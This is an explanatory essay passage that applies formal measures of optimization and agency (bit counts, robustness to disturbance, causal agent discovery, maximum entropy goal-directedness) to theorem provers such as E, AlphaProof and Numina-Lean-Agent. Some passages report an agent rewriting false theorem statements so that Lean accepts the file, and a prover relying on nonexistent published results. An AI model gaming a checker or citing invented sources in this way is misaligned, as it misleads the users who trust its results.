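In the toy problem, the outcome space is the set of 1,024 sequences. If the two proofs tie for first and the other 1,022 sequences tie for last, a proof scores −log<sub>2</sub>(2/1,024), or 9 bits. Any other sequence scores 0, because all 1,024 sequences are at least as good as it.

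The searching prover and the lookup prover both score 9 bits, because the formula uses only the result. The random guesser would also score 9 bits on the rare occasions when it found a proof. The searching prover would get the same score whether it found *bdaac* on its first try or its 451st.

When a proof can only pass or fail, every prover that succeeds on a given theorem gets the same number of bits, so the scores don't distinguish them. A finer ordering of proofs would. For example, if *bdaac* ranked above *cadba*, the first would score 10 bits and the second 9. A mathematician who likes short proofs could rank real provers this way, but the ordering would reflect the mathematician's preferences and perhaps not those of any prover.

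Yudkowsky's more recent wording, in the reference entry *Optimization* (2026), requires more than hitting a small target. He describes an optimization process as one that searches for actions and plans predicted to reach improbable states. The lookup prover doesn't fit this description because it doesn't search. The searching prover searches but doesn't predict which sequence will pass. AlphaProof fits better because it estimates how promising a position is before devoting more time to it.

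### How the description of a proof changes the score

Suppose a theorem has exactly one proof, which takes 20 steps, and a prover has 100 options at each step. Finding it scores 20 × log<sub>2</sub> 100, or about 133 bits. Now suppose somebody adds a lemma to the library, and citing it shortens the proof to three steps, still with 100 options at each. The score falls to about 20 bits, although the theorem is the same.

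Keeping the 20-step format would not restore the old score if the checker ignores whatever follows a completed proof. Every 20-step sequence that begins with the three-step proof would then pass. One sequence in a million begins that way, which again gives about 20 bits.

The table shows other ways to describe a proof, each on the assumption that only one possibility is correct. The numbers are illustrative, except for the 267,000 theorems in Lean's library.

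| Description of the proof | Bits for a success |
|---|---:|
| 20 steps, 100 options at each | 133 |
| 3 steps using the lemma, 100 options at each | 20 |
| 3 steps, any of 267,000 library theorems at each | 54 |
| 200 characters of text, 100 possible symbols for each | 1,329 |

The last row is the most natural description of a whole-proof language model, but most of those bits would reflect its ability to write valid Lean code at all. The true figure would also be lower, because Lean accepts many versions of the same proof that differ only in variable names or spacing.

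If the observer counts the library as part of the prover, the whole system still has the 133 bits, including the 113 that the lemma saves. Otherwise, those 113 bits could be credited to whoever proved the lemma. For an open problem, nobody knows what share of the possible sequences are proofs, so nobody can calculate the score. Yudkowsky accepted that exact values can't be calculated for most real problems and offered the measure as an ideal to approximate, like exact Bayesian updating.

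### Difficulty and solved games

Perhaps the score should reflect how hard a proof is to find. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued similarly that finding the highest peak in a range seems to take more optimization than climbing a single hill, even if both targets are equally small. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question of effort, and that effort depends on the searcher, because one mind may have a short program for a problem that another cannot solve.

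He also pointed out that if optimization meant difficulty, playing checkers would seem to no longer require any optimization, because a program can now play provably correct checkers from the opening position as mechanically as water runs downhill. Another reader objected that a game does not stop requiring optimization when somebody finds a deterministic solution. Yudkowsky clarified that he, too, counted the checkers program as an optimizer. He proposed keeping optimization power as a simple count of outcomes and treating impressiveness as a separate, more complicated idea.

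The same reasoning applies to provers. E is deterministic, and anyone can predict its answer by running the code, but this does not lower its score.

Impressiveness depends partly on what people count as a single achievement. Programmers built IBM's chess computer Deep Blue once, but it had to find good moves afresh in every game. When people see an obvious program for solving many problems, they tend to be no more impressed by all the solutions than by the program. The lookup prover is an extreme case. If its table held proofs for ten independent toy problems, it would score 90 bits for returning them, the same as the searching prover would for finding them, but most people would credit whoever filled the table.

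### Choosing a baseline

The original formula assumes that all outcomes would be equally likely without the prover. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces this assumption with a *default distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. The score becomes the negative base-2 logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one the system reached. If the default distribution is uniform, this is the original formula.

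The choice of default can change the score greatly. In the toy problem, a success is worth 9 bits if the default is a single random guess. If the default is instead to submit 451 different sequences, chosen at random, and return a proof if one turns up, it succeeds about 69% of the time, so a success is worth only 0.54 bits. By this standard the searching prover has done little better than chance, which seems fair, since alphabetical order is unrelated to where the proofs are.

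For a language model, the default could be one attempt by the same model. If the model proves a theorem once in 8,192 attempts on average, a success scores 13 bits against that default, compared with perhaps hundreds or thousands against random text. The 13 bits measure what repeated sampling and checking add to the model, while the larger figure also includes everything the model learned in training.

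In the comments on the post, one reader argued that choosing the default is the entire problem. Getting a taco takes little optimization in Berkeley and a great deal in a desert, so the score is meaningless unless the default describes the surroundings correctly. Another reader objected that someone who understood a system completely would never be surprised by it, so for that person nothing would be an optimizer. The reply was that the default is what would be expected if no optimizer were present, whatever the observer knows. This works for E, since an engineer can predict E's proof exactly and still agree that a random sequence of steps would rarely be a proof. It is less clear what text to expect without a language model.

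*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also replaces the actual outcome's score with an average over the possible outcomes. The random guesser then scores 9/512, or about 0.018 bits, on every run and no longer gets full credit for a lucky guess. The other two toy provers both succeed every time on this problem, so this average does not distinguish them, but an average over problems does. If somebody chooses a new pair of proofs at random for each problem, the searching prover still averages 9 bits, while the lookup prover, which always returns *bdaac*, drops to 0.018. Yudkowsky distinguished raw optimization power in one domain from intelligence, which he called "efficient cross-domain optimization".

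The post discusses measures that also account for how much better one outcome is than another, but presents none as satisfactory. One candidate measures value relative to the worst outcome, then calculates what share of the default's expected value comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Oddly, if a proof is worth 1 and everything else 0, a prover scores 0 bits for finding a proof, because all of the expected value comes from proofs. The score also depends on the worst outcome in the list, even if that outcome can never happen. Adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises the score for a proof in the toy problem from 0 to about 9 bits.

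Another approach, from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, converts utility directly into bits. But the number of bits then depends on the units of utility. If the observer values a proof at 100 rather than 1, the same success produces 100 times as many bits. For a pass-or-fail goal, the original ordering of outcomes is probably good enough.

### Recovery from disturbance

The formula applies to a result regardless of how it came about. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, looked instead at how a system reaches a result. He defined an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states, its *basin of attraction*, into a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so even if something disturbs it on the way.

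One of his examples is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce an error. If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, the next steps correct the change, and the program eventually prints the same answer. Few programs can do this. Overwriting a variable in a web server, for example, will probably crash it or produce a wrong result. Billiard balls also fail the test, because moving one mid-roll changes where they all come to rest. A bottle with its cap on fails too, because the cap keeps the water in but does not bring back a molecule that has got out.

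The searching prover's working memory is a count of the sequences it has submitted. If someone resets the count to zero after 300 submissions, the prover starts again from *aaaaa* and finds *bdaac* 451 submissions later. If someone sets the count to 500, the prover misses *bdaac* but finds *cadba*, the 565th sequence, which is also a proof. A count of 600 puts the prover past both proofs and outside its basin of attraction, so it fails unless the program returns to the beginning of the list. The lookup prover is much less tolerant of changes to its memory. If someone changes its stored entry from *bdaac* to *bdaad*, which is not a proof, it returns *bdaad* every time.

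The test therefore distinguishes two systems with the same optimization power. The comparison is a little unfair, because the test changes a temporary variable in one prover and permanent data in the other, and a small change to the searching prover's code would probably break it too. But Flint's definition requires recovery from only some disturbances. He expected a robot that moves a vase to cope with many changes to the vase but to stop working after a tiny change to its own code. The searching prover recovers from most changes to its count, while the lookup prover cannot restore any of its parts.

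E can recover from some damage to its memory. In the example about whether 12 is even, suppose someone deletes the clause "12 is even" before E picks it. E then picks "12 is not a multiple of four", combines this with the axiom that 12 is a multiple of four, and still reaches a contradiction. If someone deletes both clauses, E has nothing left to process and stops without a proof, because it does not repeat the inferences that produced them.

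A whole-proof language model writes its code from left to right, so it cannot remove a faulty line that someone inserts halfway through, and Lean will usually reject the result. The model might still catch a mistake in the ordinary-language reasoning it writes before the code. Numina-Lean-Agent would probably cope better with a faulty line, because Lean would report the error and the agent could edit the file. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, though it would be easy to run.

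The result also depends on what counts as the system. Flint analyzed complete physical systems, including whatever does the optimizing. If someone unplugs a laptop running E, the laptop alone will not recover, but a system that also includes a logician who wants the theorem proved usually will.

A system can pass Flint's test without being an agent. A tree passes because it keeps growing after losing a branch, and a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also passes. *Defining optimization* treats such simple cases as a difficulty, since people are usually interested in optimization that is surprising or impressive. Flint answered that optimization comes in degrees. A robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system robust to more disturbances than gravity alone does.

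He also considered how easily someone could give the system a different target. Retargeting E or AlphaProof only takes changing a few symbols in the theorem, and retargeting the searching prover only takes connecting a different checker. To retarget the lookup prover, someone has to find the new proof first.

### Selection and control

Demski (2019) argued in *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimization" for two rather different things. In *selection*, a process constructs a candidate, evaluates it, and tries another. Trying one candidate does not change the quality of the next, and only the final output matters. In *control*, a system follows a single path, and each action affects what it can do later. For example, a heat-seeking missile flies only once, so it cannot try a thousand trajectories and keep the best one.

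The distinction affects how informative the score is. Selection has explicit candidates, so an observer can compare the chosen one with a random one. With control, the observer has to imagine the paths the system did not take and decide how likely each was.

The searching prover is a clear case of selection. E also selects among candidates, since it derives many clauses and loses only time and memory on those it doesn't need. But a good search also has to decide what to try next. Demski described this as control inside the search, because each trial uses computing time that the search cannot recover. E makes this decision with a rule for picking the next clause, and AlphaProof makes it with a trained network.

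A whole-proof language model combines control and selection differently. Writing one proof is control, since each token limits what can follow and the model can't revise earlier tokens within that attempt. Generating 8,192 proofs and keeping any that Lean accepts is the simplest kind of selection, a filter.

Tool-using agents combine selection and control, as Demski described for chess programs. A chess program has to play each game well, move by move, but it chooses each move by comparing many possibilities. Numina-Lean-Agent can try several tactics at the same point in a proof, which is selection. It also edits files that its later steps depend on, and it spends money on computing. If it worked on a copy and restored it after each failed attempt, its edits would be closer to selection. It sometimes rewrote a false statement, which changes the task and is closer to control.

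Demski was not sure he had found the right way to distinguish selection from control. Natural selection is a counterexample to one candidate, which separates processes where only the end result matters from those where every step counts, because he regarded it as selection even though it operates continuously on living populations. He also suggested that selection and control may be ways of analyzing a system more than kinds of system. A chess program is a controller when one asks how it will do against an opponent, and a selector when one looks at its search through possible moves.

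### Searching a model and searching the world

Wentworth (2021) argues in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* that what usually matters about a search is where it takes place. Suppose someone wants the heaviest rock in a pile, up to a reference weight. They could compare the rocks on a balance, keeping the best so far, or they could weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet. Both searches can use exactly the same algorithm, but after searching the spreadsheet, the person still has to find the right rock in the pile.

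A model takes work to build, but people can use it for many tasks, including some they did not foresee. Searching the world directly requires fewer assumptions. For example, a badly calibrated scale or a typing error can ruin the spreadsheet method, while the direct method relies only on the balance.

Formal proof is unusual because this extra step almost disappears. E works entirely on clauses in its memory, and if its inferences are valid, the chain it outputs is already the proof. A plan for a bridge may fail because the ground is softer than the model assumed, but a valid formal proof can fail in a comparable way only if the formal statement doesn't express what the mathematician meant.

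The distinction between searching a model and testing candidates directly is more useful for provers built on language models. When Numina-Lean-Agent's informal prover drafts a solution, it searches a model of the mathematics, which can be wrong. The prover that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran sometimes relied on published results that did not exist. Submitting code to Lean is closer to testing directly, since the answer comes from the checker itself. AlphaProof's network resembles a stored record, perhaps a rough one, of which tactics tend to work, learned from training on millions of statements.

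Some readers of Wentworth's post doubted that the difference was real. They argued that a spreadsheet is also a physical object, so both searches happen in the world and differ only in where they store the information. For provers, the distinction depends partly on where one draws the prover's boundary. Calls to Lean are internal trials if Lean is part of the prover, and actions in the world if it is not.

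### Proofs and the rest of the world

A prover's score can be very high when the outcomes are possible proofs, but it is undefined when they are states of the surrounding world, because nobody has specified how to rank those states for the prover. An undefined score differs from a score of zero, which would mean that the prover had reached the worst outcome in a known ordering.

Yudkowsky illustrated the role of preferences with a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing the switch into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty about something people care about. By the laws of thermodynamics, it also releases a little waste heat, which people have no preference about. Optimization is possible only because preferences cover some features of the world but not others. A run of E uses electricity, warms a room and fills some memory, but the goal of proving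 a theorem does not rank outcomes by any of these.

An observer could extend the ordering to states of the world by ranking every state that contains a proof of the theorem above every state that does not. But this leaves a great many states tied. A world in which E finishes in a minute would rank equally with one in which it occupies every computer in the building for a year. The extended goal also does not improve predictions about E. E can only derive clauses and choose among them, so an observer who attributes to it a goal about its own clauses will predict the same behavior.

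For a tool-using agent, the choice of ordering does affect the predictions. An agent that prefers to use fewer resources, for example, should stop using them once it has a proof. An observer would have to establish how the agent trades off files, money and computing time against a finished proof before assigning a score over them. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness* also requires a stated goal, though it scores choices rather than results. A score of 133 bits over sequences of proof steps can't be used to predict what a prover would do with files or money, although some theorists of AI risk argue that a sufficiently hard search is dangerous in itself.

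## The causal definition: whether a prover adapts to what its actions do

The searching prover and the lookup prover both have 9 bits of optimization power. But if somebody replaces the checker with one that accepts two different sequences, the searching prover will find one of them, while the lookup prover will still return *bdaac*. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way.

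A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not meet the definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit does meet it, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The lookup prover resembles the rock. Kenton and colleagues count excluding such cases as an advantage over Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, which uses only a system's actual behavior and may therefore mistake an accidentally optimal system for an agent. Kenton and colleagues also aim to identify which part of a system is the agent, which Flint's account of optimizing systems leaves open.

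### Causal graphs and mechanism variables

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to any other it directly influences. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. *Agency from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who waters his grass with a sprinkler. Turning the sprinkler on by hand changes the grass, but painting the grass green does not turn on the sprinkler, so the arrow runs from the sprinkler to the grass.

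This graph does not show why Mr Jones waters as much as he does. To show this, the researchers give each ordinary variable a *mechanism variable* that specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The sprinkler's mechanism variable is Mr Jones's watering policy, and the grass's is how the grass responds to water. If someone replaces the lawn with grass that needs less water, Mr Jones may water less, so the graph needs an arrow from the grass's mechanism variable to his policy.

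Mechanisms in nature are usually independent of each other. Countries differ in altitude, for example, but the physical law that relates altitude to temperature is the same in all of them. An arrow from one mechanism to another is therefore a possible sign of an agent.

### How the procedure finds an agent

Kenton and colleagues explain their method with a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 75% chance of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise slips to the other side. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it chooses left, its chance is 30%.

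The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule, the iciness of the floor and the distribution of the cheese. To find the arrows, an experimenter holds every variable fixed except two, changes one of them and checks whether the other changes. If the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, the mouse should go left. If instead the floor is so icy that the mouse slips 75% of the time, it should go left and rely on slipping to the right. The distribution of the cheese and the iciness of the floor therefore both have arrows to the decision rule.

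The next step is to find out which variable the mouse values for its own sake. The experimenter cuts the link between position and cheese, for example by giving the mouse cheese half the time wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in iciness, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The arrow from the cheese's mechanism remains under the same test, because the cheese has no further effects to cut. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that remains *terminal* if it also disappears when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. They classify the variable whose mechanism sends a terminal arrow as a utility and the variable whose mechanism receives it as a decision. The procedure therefore labels the mouse's choice a decision and the cheese its utility, and leaves the mouse's position as a chance variable.

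The mouse can adapt only if it has some way to learn about the change. The experimenter could run many trials with the cheese in its new place and record the mouse's choices once they settle. Moving the cheese in a single trial, after the mouse has learned its habits, would not test whether it adapts, because the mouse could not know the cheese had moved.

The proof that the procedure labels every variable correctly relies on strong assumptions, including that every agent chooses the best policy in every situation, which no real prover does. Detecting a decision requires only that the graph include something the agent is trying to influence, and that the experimenter can make changes that alter the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. But under these weaker conditions, the procedure may find decisions where there are none. It also doesn't measure degrees of agency, whereas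 maximum entropy goal-directedness uses similar causal models to calculate a score.

### A causal graph for a prover

A simple graph for a prover needs four ordinary variables.

| Variable | Meaning | Mechanism variable |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The theorem the user submits | How users choose theorems |
| Proof | The sequence of steps the prover returns | The prover's policy |
| Verdict | Whether the checker accepts the proof | The acceptance rule |
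| Success | Whether the user got what they wanted | What the user counts as success |

The theorem influences both the proof and the verdict, because the checker also reads the theorem. The proof influences the verdict, and the verdict influences success. A prover adapts in the relevant sense if its policy changes when the acceptance rule does. All provers return different proofs for different theorems, but a fixed policy can do this because the theorem is one of its inputs.

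"Validity" would be a poor choice of variable. Kenton and colleagues advise modelers to use only variables they know how to measure and set. An engineer can reprogram a checker to reject a correct proof, but nobody can change whether a given sequence of steps follows from the axioms.

Suppose the toy checker now accepts *acbda* and *dabbc* instead of *bdaac* and *cadba*. The searching prover returns *acbda* on its 157th try, while the lookup prover returns *bdaac*, which the checker rejects. An arrow runs from the acceptance rule to the searching prover's policy but not to the lookup prover's, so only the searching prover meets the informal definition of an agent.

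The searching prover fares less well when the procedure is applied strictly. An arrow is terminal only if it disappears once the choice of proof has no effect on the verdict. A checker that accepts everything and one that rejects everything both remove that effect, so an agent that wanted acceptance would have no reason to treat them differently. The searching prover returns *aaaaa* if the checker accepts everything, but runs out of sequences and returns nothing if the checker rejects everything. Kenton and colleagues rule out such differences by assuming that an agent always breaks ties between equally good policies in the same way. A programmer could remove this difference by making the searching prover return *aaaaa* whenever its list ran out, but that would hardly make it more of an agent.

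### Changing what the checker accepts

For real provers, a suitable intervention is to ban one kind of step. For E, this could be one of its inference rules. For provers that use Lean, it could be `linarith`, a tactic that automates linear arithmetic. A fault in Lean also changes the acceptance rule, though unintentionally.

With fixed settings, the saturation prover E does not respond to the ban. It does not call an outside checker, so it produces the same proof as before, which the checker now rejects. An engineer could remove the banned rule from E's code, but this would be an intervention on E's policy, so E's response to it would not show that E adapts.

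Suppose a script runs E with many different settings on a library of problems, counts how many proofs the checker accepts, and keeps the best settings. If some settings avoid the banned rule, the script will tend to choose them. E and the script together are an agent by the causal definition, although E alone still isn't. If the developers tune the settings by hand, the system that adapts includes the developers. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will not adapt, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat.

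Under the causal definition, the same is true of systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because its weights no longer change. If `linarith` were banned after training, a whole-proof language model such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 would therefore keep using it and keep failing. If the ban came during training, proofs that used `linarith` would earn no reward, and training would shift the model towards other methods. This would work only if the model sometimes found another method by chance, since a problem on which every attempt failed would provide no successful proof to learn from.

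If the researchers gave every proof a reward of 1/2 regardless of the verdict, training would no longer respond to the acceptance rule. The procedure would therefore label the verdict as a means and the reward as the utility.

The frozen model's result may depend on how the experimenter announces the ban. Kenton and colleagues remark that a human is easy to test because one can explain the change in ordinary language, and the same is true of a language model. If a user wrote "do not use `linarith`" in the prompt, a model that followed the instruction would produce different proofs without any retraining. A specialized prover might ignore the instruction, but testing this would take only a few minutes.

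AlphaProof could adapt to the ban at three speeds. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) explains that Lean tries each proposed tactic during a search, and the system discards the invalid ones. If Lean rejects `linarith` then, the search will take other branches within the same run. But Lean also checks the complete proof separately after the search, and a custom command verifies that the proof uses only three standard axioms. If the ban applies only to this last check, the search will already have stopped and cannot adapt.

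AlphaProof trains at test time on variants of a hard theorem, which takes days. If Lean rejected `linarith` throughout that training, the network would propose it less often by the end, so the policy itself adapts at this timescale.

The main training would adapt more slowly, and perhaps incompletely. Hubert and colleagues drew 10% of each training batch from human-written proofs in Lean's library. If those proofs still used `linarith`, the network would keep learning a tactic that no longer worked. Training also favored short proofs, because the network lost one point for each tactic. If the researchers had rewarded long proofs instead, the policy would presumably have learned to write long ones. The utility in AlphaProof's graph is therefore closer to the length of the proof than to whether the checker accepts it.

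**Tool-using agents.** Numina-Lean-Agent would receive Lean's error message and probably rewrite the proof without `linarith`, perhaps within minutes. Its weights would not change, so it would have to rediscover the ban in its next run unless something carried the information over. The basic agent that Tsoukalas and colleagues tested could adapt across sessions by using the comments it leaves for itself.

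The causal procedure could also help settle whether Numina-Lean-Agent rewrites false statements to help the mathematicians or just to produce a file that compiles. An experimenter could tell the agent that the user will accept only the original statement, while Lean still accepts either version. If the agent stops rewriting statements, its policy responds to what the user counts as success. If it continues, it may be responding only to Lean's verdict.

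| System | Response to the ban | Time needed | Agent by the causal definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E with fixed settings | None | – | No |
| E with an automatic tuner | New settings, if any avoid the step | One round of tuning | Yes, E and the tuner together |
| Frozen DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | None, unless the prompt mentions the ban | – | Generally no |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in training | Shift towards other methods | Many rounds of training | Yes, the training process |
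| AlphaProof, single search | Takes other branches | Minutes or hours | Depends on the graph |
| AlphaProof training at test time | New weights | Days | Yes |
| Numina-Lean-Agent, single run | Revises the proof after an error | Minutes or hours | Depends on the graph |

### When a reply is an observation

The last column depends on the graph in two cases because the simple graph leaves out everything that happens before the prover returns its answer. Suppose a modeler adds a variable for each sequence the searching prover submits and for each reply from the checker. The replies are now observations, and each one influences the next submission. The prover's policy is to submit the next sequence in alphabetical order after a rejection and to stop after an acceptance. A new acceptance rule changes the replies, and through them the submissions, but not this policy. The graph therefore has no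 arrow from the acceptance rule to the policy, and the procedure finds no agent.

The searching prover is therefore an agent in the simple graph but not in the detailed one, even though both graphs describe it correctly. The same problem arises for AlphaProof's search, Numina-Lean-Agent's revisions, and the training of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whose weights are updated by a fixed program with Lean's verdicts as its observations. In a sufficiently detailed graph, every deterministic program follows one fixed rule, so none of the agents in the table would still count as agents.

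Kenton and colleagues simplify a graph of a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The detailed graph shows two rounds, and the policy for the second depends on the choice and reward in the first. They then remove the first round's choice and reward and merge the two rounds into one. In the merged graph, the policy responds to the payoffs, and the procedure finds an agent. A modeler can treat the searching prover in the same way, with each submission as a round, but then has to decide whether an episode is one submission or one theorem. Earlier replies are experience the prover has learned from if an episode is one submission, and observations within the episode if it is one theorem.

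Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of relativity, noting that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure finds an agent, and that whether a variable is a decision or a utility depends on what else is in the graph. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. If the modeler leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes a decision, because a different temperature scale would have led someone to build a different thermometer. Similarly, the lookup prover's answer becomes a decision if the acceptance rule changes early enough for somebody to fill the table differently, and the adaptation then comes from that person.

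They advise choosing variables that matter to the modeler, either because an agent might use them to influence something or because they are valuable in themselves. For most users of a prover, these are the theorem and the finished proof, which favors the simple graph. An engineer who pays for each call to Lean would also care about the individual submissions. This advice helps a modeler choose a useful graph, but it does not settle whether the searching prover is an agent in any deeper sense. The way the prover's answers change under the new rule, and the time this takes, are the same in every graph and probably more useful to know than the verdict.

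The procedure can also miscount agents, because it assigns all decisions with the same utility to one agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is an error in an example where a human and a robot share a goal. The procedure would probably also count OpenProver's planner, workers and critics as one agent, though many people would agree with that.

In an online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, a reader objected that "agent" has too many other meanings and suggested "consequentialist" instead. That word fits some of these results better. A script that tunes E's settings chooses them by their consequences, but it sounds odd to call the script an agent.

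### What a robust prover would have to know

A system can adapt by trial and error without knowing in advance what a change will do. The searching prover can handle any acceptance rule that allows at least one proof, but it has to submit sequences until one passes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider systems that are told about a change but cannot retrain. They prove that if such a system does well immediately after any of a large enough range of changes, its policy contains an approximate causal model of its environment.

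"Does well" means that the system's *regret*, the gap between its expected utility and the best possible, stays below some bound. The changes are interventions on the variables in the environment, including random mixtures of interventions. If regret is zero under all of them, an observer can use the system's choices to recover the exact causal graph and probabilities for the variables that influence utility. As regret increases, the recovered model becomes less accurate and may leave out weak causal links. The result holds for almost all environments, except finely balanced ones in which a variable happens not to affect expected utility. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse: a system with an accurate causal model has enough information to choose well after any of these changes.

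The proof works by finding the points where the best choice switches. Suppose a prover receives problems with two candidate proofs each, exactly one of which is correct, and the first is correct in 60% of problems. If it can submit only one, it should submit the first. Somebody then replaces a fraction *r* of the problems with ones where the second candidate is correct, and tells the prover what *r* is. The first candidate is now correct with probability 0.6 × (1 − *r*), which falls below one half when *r* exceeds 1/6. An observer who doesn't know the original 60% can raise *r* until the prover switches at 1/6, and then calculate 0.5 / (1 − 1/6) = 0.6. The prover's choices therefore reveal a fact about its environment, whether or not it represents that fact explicitly.

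It isn't obvious what counts as a prover's environment, but it must be something people can change, such as the supply of problems (as in the example) or Lean's rules, time limits or library. Mathematics itself doesn't qualify, because nobody can change whether a theorem follows from the axioms. If a user told a robust prover that a lemma was no longer in the library, the prover would need to represent which theorems and tactics relied on it. That representation is a causal model of Lean. It need not cover computers, money or people unless the changes the prover can handle involve them.

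Most current provers probably don't meet the theorem's conditions. E and the frozen DeepSeek-Prover-V2 do not adapt to a new acceptance rule by themselves, while the searching prover and the training processes adapt through trial and error. The theorem also excludes tasks in which a decision affects the utility by changing the environment. A whole-proof model can satisfy this restriction if the modeler treats the set of acceptable proofs as part of the environment and lets success depend directly on that set and the chosen proof. AlphaProof does not satisfy it, because each tactic changes the remaining goals. Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold for the excluded tasks too, but do not prove it.

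A later theorem covers sequences of actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a system that receives goals made up of up to *n* subgoals. Its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can estimate it from the system's policy with an error of at most

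√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For an event with a probability of one half, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect system with goals of 51 steps. Lean almost always gives the same result when the same tactic is applied in the same state, so *P* is 0 or 1 and the formula gives an error of zero. If a prover met the conditions, one could work out exactly what each tactic does from its policy.

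But these conditions are hard to meet in Lean. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, while Lean has no limit on the number of possible proof goals. If the required goals included proving any given theorem, a deterministic prover would have to prove every theorem that has a proof, because the best possible policy for each one is to write the proof down. Richens and colleagues use only a small set of either-or goals in their argument, so a less capable system could be enough. In an experiment far smaller than Lean, with 20 states and five actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from systems that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to environments that the agent can observe only in part.

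The theorem has an exception for systems whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action. Such a system can be optimal even if nothing about how the environment works can be inferred from its policy. If submitting a complete proof counts as one action, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 falls under this exception. Numina-Lean-Agent doesn't, because it has to plan a sequence of edits, searches and calls to Lean.

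Richens and colleagues also show that coping with changes to the environment takes more causal knowledge than pursuing many goals in an unchanged one. Benchmarks for provers mostly measure the second ability, since they set many theorems under one version of the checker. A high score on PutnamBench is therefore little evidence that a prover could adapt if the checker's rules changed.

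## Maximum entropy goal-directedness: scoring a prover against a stated goal

The causal procedure only classifies a prover as an agent or not, but a prover that finds a proof half the time seems to pursue proofs to some degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of this degree, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Like the comparison of agents and devices, it builds on Dennett's intentional stance. The observer states a goal, works out how a system pursuing it would behave, and measures how much better this predicts the real system's choices than a uniform guess does.

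### Predicting an imperfect agent

A goal alone is enough to predict only what a perfect agent would do. To predict agents that make mistakes, MacDermott and colleagues use the *principle of maximum entropy*, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced in 1957. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a uniform choice among the toy problem's 1,024 sequences has 10 bits. The principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts, because it adds the fewest assumptions. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) mentions another justification. If an adversary could pick the true distribution from those that fit the facts, this choice would minimize the expected log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what actually happens.

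Suppose an observer knows only that a prover solves the toy problem half the time. The observer has no evidence that it favors particular sequences, such as *bdaac* when it succeeds and *aaaaa* when it fails. So the maximum entropy policy gives each of the two proofs a probability of 1/4 and spreads the remaining half evenly over the 1,022 other sequences.

MacDermott and colleagues construct such a policy for every attainable level of expected utility. For a single choice, the probability of each option is proportional to exp(*β* × expected utility), where *β* is a *rationality parameter*. At *β* = 0 the policy chooses at random, and as *β* grows it concentrates on the best options. A negative *β* favors the worst ones. If an accepted proof has a utility of 1 and anything else 0, a success rate of one half corresponds to exp(*β*) = 511, so each proof is 511 times as likely as each failure.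 For a series of choices, the calculation works backwards from the last one, and an earlier choice becomes more probable if it leaves many good continuations open.

### The score and its properties

Let π be the system's actual policy, and let *q* stand for any of the maximum entropy policies for the stated utility *U*. The score is:

MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max<sub>*q*</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[Σ (log *q*(*d* | *o*) − log(1/*n*))]

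Here *d* is a choice, *o* is what the system observes before making it, and *n* is the number of options. The sum runs over all choices, and E<sub>π</sub> is the average over the system's actual behavior. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts a choice, and the second measures how well a uniform guess predicts it.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50 under this policy and −0.69 under a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69. These figures use natural logarithms; in bits, the two scores are 0.28 and 1.

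If the observer doesn't know the goal, the score is the highest that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. The class can include every utility function that depends only on a chosen set of *target variables*. If the target variable is whether the mouse gets cheese, the class effectively has only three utility functions, which represent wanting cheese, wanting to avoid it, and being indifferent.

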